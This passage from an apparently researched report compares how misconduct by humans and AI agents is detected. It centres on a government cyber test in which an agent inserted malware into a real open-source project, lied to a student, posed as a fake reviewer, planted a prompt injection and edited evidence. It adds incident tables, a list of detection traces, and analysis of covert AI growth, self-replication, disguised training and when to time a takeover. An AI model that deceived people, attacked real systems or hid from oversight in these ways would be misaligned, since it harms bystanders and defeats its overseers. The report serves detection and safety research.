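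Publicity about XZ Utils made the pattern easier to recognise. In April 2024, less than three weeks after Freund's warning, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software, announced that it had received a similar series of emails. The senders wanted to become maintainers of a popular project despite having done little work on it, and the foundation refused.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team. Most of the changes carry China's time zone and a few carry Eastern European times, but these come from the settings of the author's computer, which anyone can alter. Many security specialists suspect a government, because the operation took years, required considerable skill and brought in no money. Those are fair grounds for suspicion, but they don't show which country was responsible. The intended victims are also unknown,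 since Freund found the backdoor before anyone is known to have used it.

### The British test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests what AI models can do before the public can use them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The models had to break into the simulated machines and retrieve a flag.

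AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

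AISI ran the challenge 122 times. It counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet without its approval, across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures are weak evidence about which model is safer. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single Mythos 5 agent.

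That agent may have had an impossible task. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account of AISI's technical report, explains that a mistake in the instructions put the intended way into the range off limits in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but notes that agents in some other runs misbehaved even with correct instructions. Willison (2026) finds the attacks entirely unsurprising, given unrestricted internet access and no classifiers, but AISI had not expected agents to use the internet against real people.

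### An agent invents a colleague

The agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional setting of the range. One matched the name of a repository (a project's collection of code) on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain appeared in its own machine's record of recent internet lookups. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that if it added malicious code to a program called myNetwork, a computer inside the range would install the next update and give the agent access.

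It studied the two developers, collected their email addresses and checked when the one it was targeting was usually online. It then submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) as "miraholt31". The change fixed a real bug but also contained a dropper, a small program that downloads more malware. The dropper was designed not to run during GitHub's automatic tests, where someone might have noticed it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, anyone who later downloaded myNetwork's installer could have been infected.

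Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas with no connection to myNetwork, found the dropper and posted a public warning that the change contained malware. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters story, he had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to so he could improve his CV.

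The agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new version and described the old one as left over from private testing. It also opened a second account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program, and had her say that she had checked the code and found it safe. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it planned to post her comment a few minutes after its own, so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

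Meanwhile, the agent sent five messages through a file-transfer service under invented names. Two contained malicious files, and the rest urged the maintainer to accept the change. Demir also found instructions that the agent had hidden in a bug report on another program, myPhotos, where an AI coding assistant would see them but a person reading the page would not. This technique is called prompt injection.

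The false witness nearly convinced Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code on an isolated system and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

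AISI's main account of the incident credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Demir had warned the maintainer first. Demir thought he was arguing with people until AISI contacted him. He recognised the code as malicious without knowing who was behind it, and that was enough to stop the attack.

The agent may not have known whether the people were real. It decided that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI has reached no firm conclusion on this. The agent was trying to finish a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests it wanted lasting access for any other purpose. Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare report in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage* Anthropic's response that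 the deliberately permissive test conditions did not represent any of its production models.

### The alert in London

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. The most serious run had lasted 34.5 hours, and Demir had probably posted his warning before anyone at AISI knew of the attack.

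AISI could attribute the activity almost immediately because it had the transcripts, which usually belong to the model's developer. OpenAI did not learn that one of its models was involved until AISI told it on 3 August. AISI staff eventually reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, using automated scanning and expert readers.

AISI received the alert partly by luck. The agent had used Tor to try to open GitHub accounts, but it failed the site's CAPTCHA. It then switched to a different relay, where GitHub didn't require one. If it had started with that relay, AISI might not have received the Tor alert. AISI concedes that its monitoring was general and worked after the fact, and that none of it was designed to watch the evaluation live. It is now adding live monitoring and checking earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

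### Traces on other people's computers

The agent rewrote the history of its proposed change and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. This changed what later visitors would see, but Demir had already tested the code. GitHub also emails new comments to people who follow a discussion, and later edits do not change those emails. Reuters checked Demir's account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. XZ's mailing list likewise sent every subscriber a copy of Kumar's and Ens's complaints.

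Agents in other runs left traces too. One Mythos 5 agent put harmful code in packages that a GitHub service examined automatically, and the code ran in at least 53 of the service's isolated containers. AISI found no sign that the code escaped. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the agent appealed, posing as a human. GitHub noticed the abuse while the agent was still running, but apparently did not realise that the user was an AI. The moderator of the German wiki had similarly deleted the agents' posts as spam.

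The suspended account would have been hard to attribute from GitHub's records alone, because the agent had left its login token in public and agents in other runs found it and took control of the account. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a token that another company's agent had left exposed. An investigator could have identified an account correctly but been wrong about which agent, or even which company's model, had used it.

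AISI and GitHub later removed material the agent had left on the site and notified the users the agent had dealt with. Removing the material protects anyone who might have run the code, but outsiders now depend more on AISI's version of events. AISI says it intends to have METR review the incident independently.

### Years among volunteers, hours in a test

As far as anyone knows, the person or team behind the name Jia Tan used their own computers, and no supervisor had a record of what they were doing. The other XZ contributors saw only the messages and the code, and for two years most of the code was good. The AISI agent worked on AISI's machines, where its traffic passed through a monitor and the software around it recorded its commands. Its transcript also recorded its planning, though nobody was reading it yet.

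The agent also had no time to earn anyone's trust. Its account was new, and its first contribution to myNetwork contained malware. A maintainer has much less reason to accept a risky change from a stranger than from someone who has fixed bugs for two years. Jia Tan was patient and kept the early actions harmless, so there was hardly any evidence to expose the scheme until the end, while the agent produced incriminating evidence within hours.

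Jia Tan had to do real work for more than two years to get a backdoor that lasted less than five weeks, and the plan could have failed at any time if a colleague had retired, lost interest or changed how the software worked. In late February 2024, a developer proposed removing the indirect connection between XZ and the login program for unrelated reasons, which would have made the backdoor useless on many systems.

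### Who held which piece

When an intrusion depends on persuasion, the people the attacker talks to become witnesses. An attacker who steals a password doesn't have to speak to anyone, but Jia Tan corresponded with Collin for years, and the AISI agent argued with Demir in public. In a separate test, Mythos 5 had no maintainer to persuade because it published a malicious package directly to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

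The additional records went to many different people.

| Kind of record | Who had it for XZ Utils | Who had it for the British test |
|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Readers of the mailing list | Visitors to the projects' GitHub pages |
| Private messages | Collin | The two developers and a file-transfer service |
| Account details | Email providers and GitHub | Email providers and GitHub |
| Harmful code | Linux distributors and anyone who downloaded it | Anyone who opened the pull request |
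| Odd behaviour on a computer | Freund and other testers | Demir and AISI |
| The actor's own plans | Whoever was behind Jia Tan | AISI |

AISI could connect the evidence because the transcripts in the last row described everything in the other rows. For XZ, the records in that row were unavailable, and the holders of the other records had no reason to contact one another. Collin had no access to the email providers' login records. The distributors had the package but probably would not have read two-year-old mailing list complaints before installing it.

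The backdoor was causing errors like the ones Freund later remembered, and testers at Red Hat noticed them in early March 2024. Richard Jones, a Red Hat engineer, later said that he had worked with Jia Tan to fix them. On 9 March, Jia Tan released version 5.6.1, which reduced the errors but left the backdoor in place. Later that month, someone calling himself Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the new version, and others with unfamiliar names supported him. Debian updated the package two days later.

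## The three routes compared

The XZ scheme and the British test both used invented people to get harmful code past a maintainer, but the XZ scheme ran for more than two years and the British test for days. Differences this large appear on every route. Some cases in the table have two detection lags because the lag depends on who found out or which action counts as the first.

| Case | Route | Main records | Who held them | Could the actor erase them? | What led to discovery | Detection lag | Was the actor hiding? |
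|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LuBian | Financial | Public ledger | Anyone | No | Blockchain analysis | 3 days at most for the victim; 4 years 7 months for the public | Yes, by leaving the coins alone |
| Bybit | Financial | Public ledger | Anyone | No | The exchange saw the loss | Almost none | Could not hide the loss |
| Binance | Financial, after a break-in | Public ledger; staff messages and devices | Anyone; Binance | Not the ledger | The theft itself | Short from the theft; months from the break-in | Yes |
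| Archegos | Financial | Swap contracts, emails, chats | A dozen banks; Archegos | Not the banks' copies | Unpaid margin calls | At least 6 months | Yes |
| North Korean workers | Financial | Payroll, deliveries, deposits | Employers, couriers, a bank | No | A criminal investigation | About 3 years | Yes |
| ROME | Financial | Firewall alerts, training records | Alibaba | Unknown | A firewall alert | Unknown | No sign of it |
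| Test-network wallet | Financial | Public ledger; transcript | Anyone; OpenAI | Not the ledger | A search of old transcripts | 91 days | Disputed |
| Hugging Face | Cyber | Server logs; transcripts | Hugging Face; OpenAI | Partly | Several odd events together | Under 3 days; 9 for OpenAI to learn its role | Seldom from people |
| SolarWinds | Cyber | Logs; altered updates | SolarWinds; its customers | Logs yes, customers' copies no | An alert about a second phone | About 23 months | Yes |
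| Volt Typhoon | Cyber | Logs | Network owners | Yes | At one utility, a call from the FBI | 9 months to over 5 years | Yes |
| Reddit experiment | Persuasion | Comments; login records | Anyone; Reddit | Comments only | The researchers owned up | Over 5 months | Yes |
| German wiki | Public messages between agents | Posts; server logs | Anyone | Posts only | A search for stray agents | About 4 weeks for OpenAI; 3 months for outsiders | A little |
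| XZ Utils | Persuasion, then cyber | Mailing list; software packages | Subscribers; distributors | No | Slow logins | 29 months from the first message; under 5 weeks from the backdoor | Yes |
| British test | Persuasion and cyber | GitHub posts, emails; transcript | GitHub users; AISI | Posts only | A student read the code; a Tor alert | Up to 3 days | Yes, from the maintainer |

The route is a poor predictor of the lag. Financial cases range from almost no lag to more than four years, and intrusions from under three days to more than five years. People directed all seven cases with a lag of five months or more, and all seven involved concealment. In the five cases where AI agents acted without being instructed to, the known lags were about three months or less. But capable agents are new, and one that began misbehaving in May 2026 could have shown a lag of at most about six months by November.

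How people found out seems to matter more. Alerts and obvious losses led to most of the quick discoveries, while people who reviewed old records found LuBian, the wallet and the wiki only after months or years. An alert works only if someone has decided beforehand what should set it off. It can also come late, as FireEye's did after intruders had spent months in its network.

### From trace to warning

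All three routes leave evidence, but it usually doesn't include what an investigator most needs to know, such as who controls the money, who was really using an account, or whether a message changed anyone's mind.

An AI can also prepare to act without leaving evidence on other people's systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so an outsider would have had no evidence to find.

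Financial records are the most durable. The blockchain entries for LuBian were intact after four years, and investigators could still read Archegos's emails after it collapsed. Intrusion logs are the least durable, mostly because they expire. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga warns that victims of AI agents may lose their evidence this way. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. A victim keeping the usual 90 days of logs would have had six days left before the earliest entries expired in the Australian case, and would have lost them about a month before the confirmation in Google's case.

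Most warnings failed because people did not recognize what the records showed, for different reasons on each route. Financial records were spread among people who each saw an ordinary transaction, or were on a public ledger that nobody was assigned to check. On the cyber route, people examined signs of intrusion but accepted an innocent explanation, as OpenAI's responders did in June. On the persuasion route, thousands of people could read the Zurich accounts' comments, but the comments looked like everyone else's. More monitoring staff would help with some of these failures, but they would also need to compare their records with those held by others.

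Even obvious misuse can go unnoticed for a while. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* cites a 2026 survey by Keeper Security in which only 24% of German companies said they could detect misused login credentials or unauthorised privileged access within minutes. Keeper sells products that address this problem, so it has an interest in the result.

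Attribution failed on more than one route. Nobody has publicly identified LuBian's thief or Jia Tan. In all five cases of misbehaving agents, the organisation running them supplied the decisive evidence or confirmed its role. Public databases of AI incidents are unlikely to replace that evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that contributions to them are voluntary and so usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

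Evidence of persuasion surfaced surprisingly early in two cases. Freund found the XZ backdoor before it reached most servers, and Demir gave a warning before the maintainer accepted the malicious change. In both cases the deception was a way to deliver code, which other people could test. Persuasion that aims only at a vote, a donation or a friendship gives outsiders nothing comparable to test. Timing varied widely in the financial cases. Companies froze much of the Binance money soon after the theft, but most of the North Korean workers' pay was gone before anyone tried to stop it.

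### Whether money is the most visible

A large theft from an honest business, such as Bybit or Binance, is about as visible as any action can be. But that visibility depends on a victim who has a reason to complain and nothing to hide. Neither LuBian nor the owner of the test-network account was such a victim.

Earned money is harder to notice than stolen money because the person paying gets something in return. The North Korean workers' employers were deceived about who was working for them, but they also got some programming done. An AI that sold useful work would leave invoices, payments and perhaps tax records, but its customers would have no loss to report.

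Financial records are therefore the most visible in hindsight. Arkham could reconstruct the LuBian theft to the day more than four years later, which would have been very difficult with ordinary server logs. Financial records gave good early warning only when money suddenly went missing or, in Archegos's case, when the firm could no longer pay what it owed.

### Erasing an intrusion

Some intruders erase their traces. Volt Typhoon cleared selected logs, and SolarWinds never found out how its attackers got in. But the two cases investigators could reconstruct in most detail, Hugging Face and the British test, also involved attempts to break into computers.

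Evidence of an intrusion is easy to erase, as expected, when the only copy is on the compromised machine, but not when someone has a copy the intruder can't reach.

A wider collection of incidents suggests that AI agents have not yet been good at erasing evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its limits and tried to deceive someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

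That finding partly results from how METR found the cases. It took 18 from its own evaluations, 21 from reports that Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. An agent that had destroyed its transcript would be unlikely to appear in any of these. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Mitiga's co-founder writes that agents have weakened their own monitors, but he gives no example, and METR's finding does not exclude failed attempts.

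Records of persuasion can also disappear, and sometimes defenders remove them. The German wiki's moderator, AISI and GitHub all did so for good reasons.

### Establishing persuasion

Investigators of a persuasion campaign may want to establish that somebody sent the messages, who sent them, and whether they made any difference. It is often easy to show that the messages exist. The XZ mailing list still has the complaints about Collin, and the Zurich comments were public from the start.

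The sender is harder to identify in persuasion cases, but the LuBian case shows that identification can be just as hard with money. AISI had a transcript, and the Zurich researchers identified themselves. Persuasion does not inherently make the sender untraceable, although investigators have little to start from on a pseudonymous forum.

The expectation holds best for the effect. Collin gave Jia Tan more responsibility after the complaints, but he was also short of time and had health problems, so he might have done so anyway. Demir could at least describe how the false witness had made him doubt himself, but someone who never learns that they were deceived cannot give such evidence.

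A deceptive AI can also leave a false record of human consent. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes AI systems that imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. Perhaps only the user could tell someone checking the record later that the approval was false.

Early warning often does not require proof that persuasion worked. Demir only had to recognise bad code, and the OpenJS Foundation only had to refuse a suspicious request. A prosecutor or researcher would need stronger evidence.

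### Twelve traces that might reveal a rogue AI

Bollinger and colleagues based their list of traces on earlier research and 14 semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but leave room for other questions. The interviews followed the Chatham House Rule, so the researchers could use what people said but could not name them. This made it easier for interviewees to be frank, but readers cannot check how much a particular interviewee knew about a subject.

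The table gives their 12 traces in shortened form. Feasibility is how practical it would be to watch for the trace, and value is how much doing so would help detect an AI outside human control. The last column is a rough comparison with the five agent cases and is not part of the paper's ratings.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Agent cases where something similar helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users share of manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High | None |
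| Doing far more than a task needs, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High | None clearly |
| Traffic to companies that run large models | Medium | High | None |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the AI is doing | Medium | High | British test |
| Unexpected connections or copying | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High | ROME, Hugging Face, British test |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | None |
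| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | British test |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | None |
| Information about suppliers' security | Medium | Medium | None |
| Statistical fingerprints, such as favoured domains or phrases | Medium | Medium | German wiki |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | None clearly |
| Continuous activity or inhuman speed | Medium | Low (easy to imitate) | Hugging Face, German wiki |

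The paper appeared on 23 June 2026, before the intrusion into Hugging Face and the British test, so these cases are a small test of its ratings. Unexpected connections, the only trace rated low in feasibility, helped in three of the five cases. That fits the rating, because the people who noticed them ran the networks and had access that outsiders lack. Inhuman speed helped more than its low value rating suggests, probably because the agents did not try to slow down, and an agent that did try could remove this clue.

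The lead interviewees trusted most was traffic to the companies that run large models, but it helped in none of the cases. It is meant for finding an agent that has left its developers or testers and still needs powerful hardware, and all the agents in these cases were still running under theirs. The cases therefore give no reason to trust the lead more or less.

Only one of the 12 traces, purchasing and budget records, is mainly about money. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that unusual bills and purchases of computing power could add to the other evidence. An AI that earned its own income and paid its bills on time might leave neither kind of evidence.

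The paper treats as the more immediate danger an AI that an institution has deployed legitimately and that gradually goes beyond its role. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Everyone could see the outage, but an agent that slowly took over purchasing decisions might cause no disruption. The paper also warns that people review an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful.

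The paper describes its methods as exploratory and unvalidated, and states that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. It gives shared transcripts the top rating for both feasibility and value. That rating may well be right, but the paper's expert adviser works for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the best-known collection of such transcripts.

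### What the incident counts measure

ITWeb reports that monthly incidents in the Centre's first study rose 4.9-fold, while general online discussion of the subject grew only 1.7-fold. This suggests that publicity does not explain the whole increase. The comparison does not rule out that users became better at recognising such behaviour or simply used agents more.

An update followed on 28 August. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June, and a running total of 1,664. ITWeb's account of the Centre's latest analysis reports that the overall rise has levelled off, which at first seems inconsistent with incidents nearly doubling in one month.

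June was probably a quiet month, so comparing July with it exaggerates the trend. If the 1,664 incidents run to the end of July, subtracting the first study's 698 and the figures for June and July leaves at least 502. Those fell between the end of that study in March and the end of May, which is about 167 a month even when spread over three full months.

Severity has risen more clearly. ITWeb reports that the more serious incidents increased from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days, and that the share scoring seven or more for severity rose from 1.9% to 6.1%.

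Eastern Eye explains that the Centre relies on posts on X, so an incident was counted only if someone noticed the behaviour, thought it significant and described it publicly. Most of this year's posts came from software developers. In one case, a developer in Melbourne asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and learned from its reply that it had already removed the person at the front. The Centre says its figures probably understate the problem, and they would exclude almost any agent that successfully hid its actions.

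Larger collections exist, but they mix many kinds of harm. Globaïa's *Real-world incident record* reports over 14,000 entries in the OECD's monitor and over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database. It attributes the rise in documented incidents to both wider use of AI and better reporting.

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose what had happened. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

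The 70 days include the time a company spent investigating, repairing and deciding what to publish, so they don't measure detection lag alone. Two of OpenAI's cases show how much this matters.

| Case | First action to discovery by OpenAI | Discovery to public report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | About 28 days | About 75 days | 103 days |
| Test-network wallet | 91 days | Up to 21 days | Up to 112 days |

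The total delays are similar, but OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki for most of that time, while it had not yet found the wallet. Faster detection would have made little difference to when the public heard about the wiki, and a rule requiring prompt disclosure would have made little difference to when it heard about the wallet. Manifold has a commercial reason to draw attention to poor disclosure, and its median leaves out incidents that companies are still keeping secret.

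### What the cases cannot show

These collections and the 14 cases in the first table include only discovered cases. Suppose people discover nine out of ten large thefts but only one out of ten persuasion campaigns, and each discovery takes a month. A table of known cases would show the same one-month lag for both, even though the campaigns were far more likely to go undiscovered.

The sample also favours cases that somebody had a reason to document. Large losses lead to lawsuits, and attacks on well-known companies attract researchers. Small sums and minor favours seldom do either, although they could add up to a great deal for a patient AI.

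As far as is known, most of the AI agents were pursuing a task somebody had given them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI called its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Such agents stop when their run ends, so they have little reason to preserve money or access for later. Their behaviour is good evidence that AI systems can take resources without permission. It is much weaker evidence of how long an AI with lasting aims would stay hidden, because most of these agents weren't trying to hide from people.

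Developers and testers also held transcripts, which an escaped system might not leave with anyone. Without the transcripts, the engineers at Alibaba would have seen mining traffic they couldn't explain and might have kept looking for an outside intruder. The wallet payment would have looked like any other entry on a test ledger. Hugging Face would still have locked out its attacker and known that it was an AI system, but not whose. Demir would still have recognised the malicious code, since he had no access to the transcript.

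## Whether a patient AI could accumulate unnoticed

No known case shows how long an AI with lasting aims could stay hidden if it tried, so the debate relies on arguments about what such an AI would need and how much of that people could see.

### Hiding, improving and growing

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI that has escaped its owners must hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks conflict. Large training runs would make the AI easier to find, but without them other AIs would overtake it. Gathering money, allies and hardware would also make it more visible and take effort away from self-improvement. The AI could alternate between hiding and growing, but that would take longer, and it would be competing with AI companies that don't have to hide.

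A commenter objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of those at the AI companies SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin accepted the point but replied that the companies' data-centre suppliers presumably know who their customers are. This is a limited safeguard, because a supplier may know only the name of a front company.

Training is hard to disguise from someone with a power meter on the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated attempts to disguise it. During training, many processors usually calculate together and then pause to share their results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The paper's detection program follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in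 1% of recordings without a main training run.

Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result, so a hidden run on the same chips would take roughly two to four times as long.

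This supports Turchin's claim that hiding slows an AI down. However, the data are simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method also requires a meter attached to the building, so it would not help with a data centre that nobody knew about.

### Preparation at the developer's expense

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a sequence that avoids much of this conflict. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, divides the sequence into four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes vastly more capable. In the third stage, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be well behaved and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly.

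In this sequence, the AI improves itself on its developer's computers before it needs to hide much. A large training run there would arouse no suspicion because the developer ordered it. By the time the AI was gathering resources in secret, it would be more capable than the people watching it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that people could not just notice a threatening superintelligence and turn it off, because it would anticipate the attempt and prepare countermeasures. It could also get resources without human help, for example by exploiting unknown security flaws in financial institutions. This argument is persuasive for an AI that is already superintelligent. The best reply is that the AI would be less capable before that point, and its developer could still test it and read its transcripts.

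Evidence suggests that secret activity could start during that earlier period, but on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to detect or shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

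METR had unusually good access, but any of the companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its information. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important.

The motive METR found also differs from the one in Bostrom's scenario. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems. A model trained this way might take extra computing power to finish a task, but it has no obvious reason to store resources for years. Today's agents may therefore have some opportunity to prepare covertly but lack the patience to do it.

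### Copies that support themselves

In 2024, METR described a threat model in which copies of an AI earn money and spread across hidden computing resources. No single copy would have to be powerful or perfectly hidden, because the others could replace any that investigators shut down. If the copies used different methods, those that earned more and avoided notice would last longer and multiply faster, so the population could become stealthier even if no copy planned it.

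*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the three central abilities in an earlier METR model and similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Turchin's argument suggests a problem with combining these abilities, because the copies would have to sell their work in competition with legitimate AI services that spend nothing on concealment, and every additional copy would need more hardware and more customers.

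Crime could make up for that disadvantage. Copies could make money through fraud instead of having to offer better services than anyone else, and they could break into servers instead of paying for them. Even legal access to servers would be hard to block completely, since a server with eight AI chips is an ordinary commercial product that a front company could rent.

The technical part of the threat model has become more plausible since 2024. In earlier tests, models could do many of the steps in copying themselves to outside servers but not the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have now hacked and self-replicated in tests, though it notes that an AI acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers. The copies would also have to support themselves for months or years while people searched for them, and a successful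 copying test is little evidence that they could.

### How much an AI gains before discovery

If an AI's resources double every *d* days and people take *L* days to detect it, its resources will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) by then. The table uses three lags: a week, the 91 days OpenAI took to discover the payment from a stranger's test-network account, and 700 days, about how long intruders were in SolarWinds' network.

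| Detection lag | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| 91 days | 8.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 700 days | About 10.6 million times | 3.8 times |

The formula breaks down at the largest figure. An AI that started with $1,000 would have more than $10 billion after 700 days, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed long before then. Fast growth attracts attention, so the lag before detection depends partly on the growth rate.

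A patient AI would grow more slowly to stay hidden for longer. It would be larger when detected only if the time to detection increased by a larger factor than the doubling time. An AI that slowed from doubling every 30 days to doubling every year would have to stay hidden for about three years, instead of 91 days, to achieve the same 8.2-fold growth. Volt Typhoon kept its access for longer than that by doing very little, so it is a poor model for an AI trying to grow.

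An AI that grows slowly also falls behind its rivals. If the rivals' resources doubled every six months and its own doubled every year, its resources relative to theirs would halve each year.

### The case for waiting decades

Yampolskiy thinks an advanced AI might accept such delays because it could be functionally immortal, so waiting even decades would matter little to it. It could become part of power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, and by the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too much to resist effectively. It might do only useful work until then, so even excellent monitoring would find nothing wrong.

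The best reply is that an AI may not get to choose how long it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's aims, or its developer might replace it with a newer model. If the AI cares only about its present aims, either would be a disaster for it. It would have to weigh the better odds that waiting brings against the risk of losing its chance.

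A made-up example shows how much that risk matters. Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 10% chance of success now, 20% after one year, 30% after two and 35% after three. The table shows each figure multiplied by the chance that the AI still exists with the same aims.

| Yearly risk of replacement or changed aims | Act now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 32.9% |
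| 20% | 10% | 16% | 19.2% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 4.4% |

At a 2% risk, the AI does best by waiting all three years. At 20% it should act after two, and at 50% it gains nothing by waiting. The post concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect, and that people may be able to defeat it. Such an attempt would be a dangerous early warning, and a better attempt could follow.

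An AI might escape this pressure by learning to protect its aims during training, which researchers call gradient hacking. The post cites work arguing that this is extremely difficult, but a sufficiently capable AI might manage it. The AI might also not mind small changes to its aims. A commenter doubts that early systems would calculate so carefully, and expects some to act too soon and others to wait too long. If so, people might catch the impatient ones and learn what to look for, but the patient ones could still be hiding.

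An AI that had already escaped would be safe from its developer's retraining, but it would become outdated. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives the example of a connection of 5 kilobits per second, over which copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. An AI might be willing to wait that long, but the copied model would be old by then.

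### Many accounts, many chances of exposure

An AI could divide its money and computing power among many accounts so that each looked unremarkable, but every added account is another that someone could find. If each of *N* accounts has a 1% chance of exposure in a year, and those chances are independent, the probability that all of them stay hidden that year is 0.99^N, or about 37% for 100 accounts and 0.7% for 500.

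Waiting adds to the risk in the same way. If each account has a 1% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that 100 accounts all stay hidden for ten years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The true rate could be much lower for accounts the AI rarely uses. The thief who emptied LuBian's addresses, for example, left the coins alone for years, so exchanges had no transactions to question.

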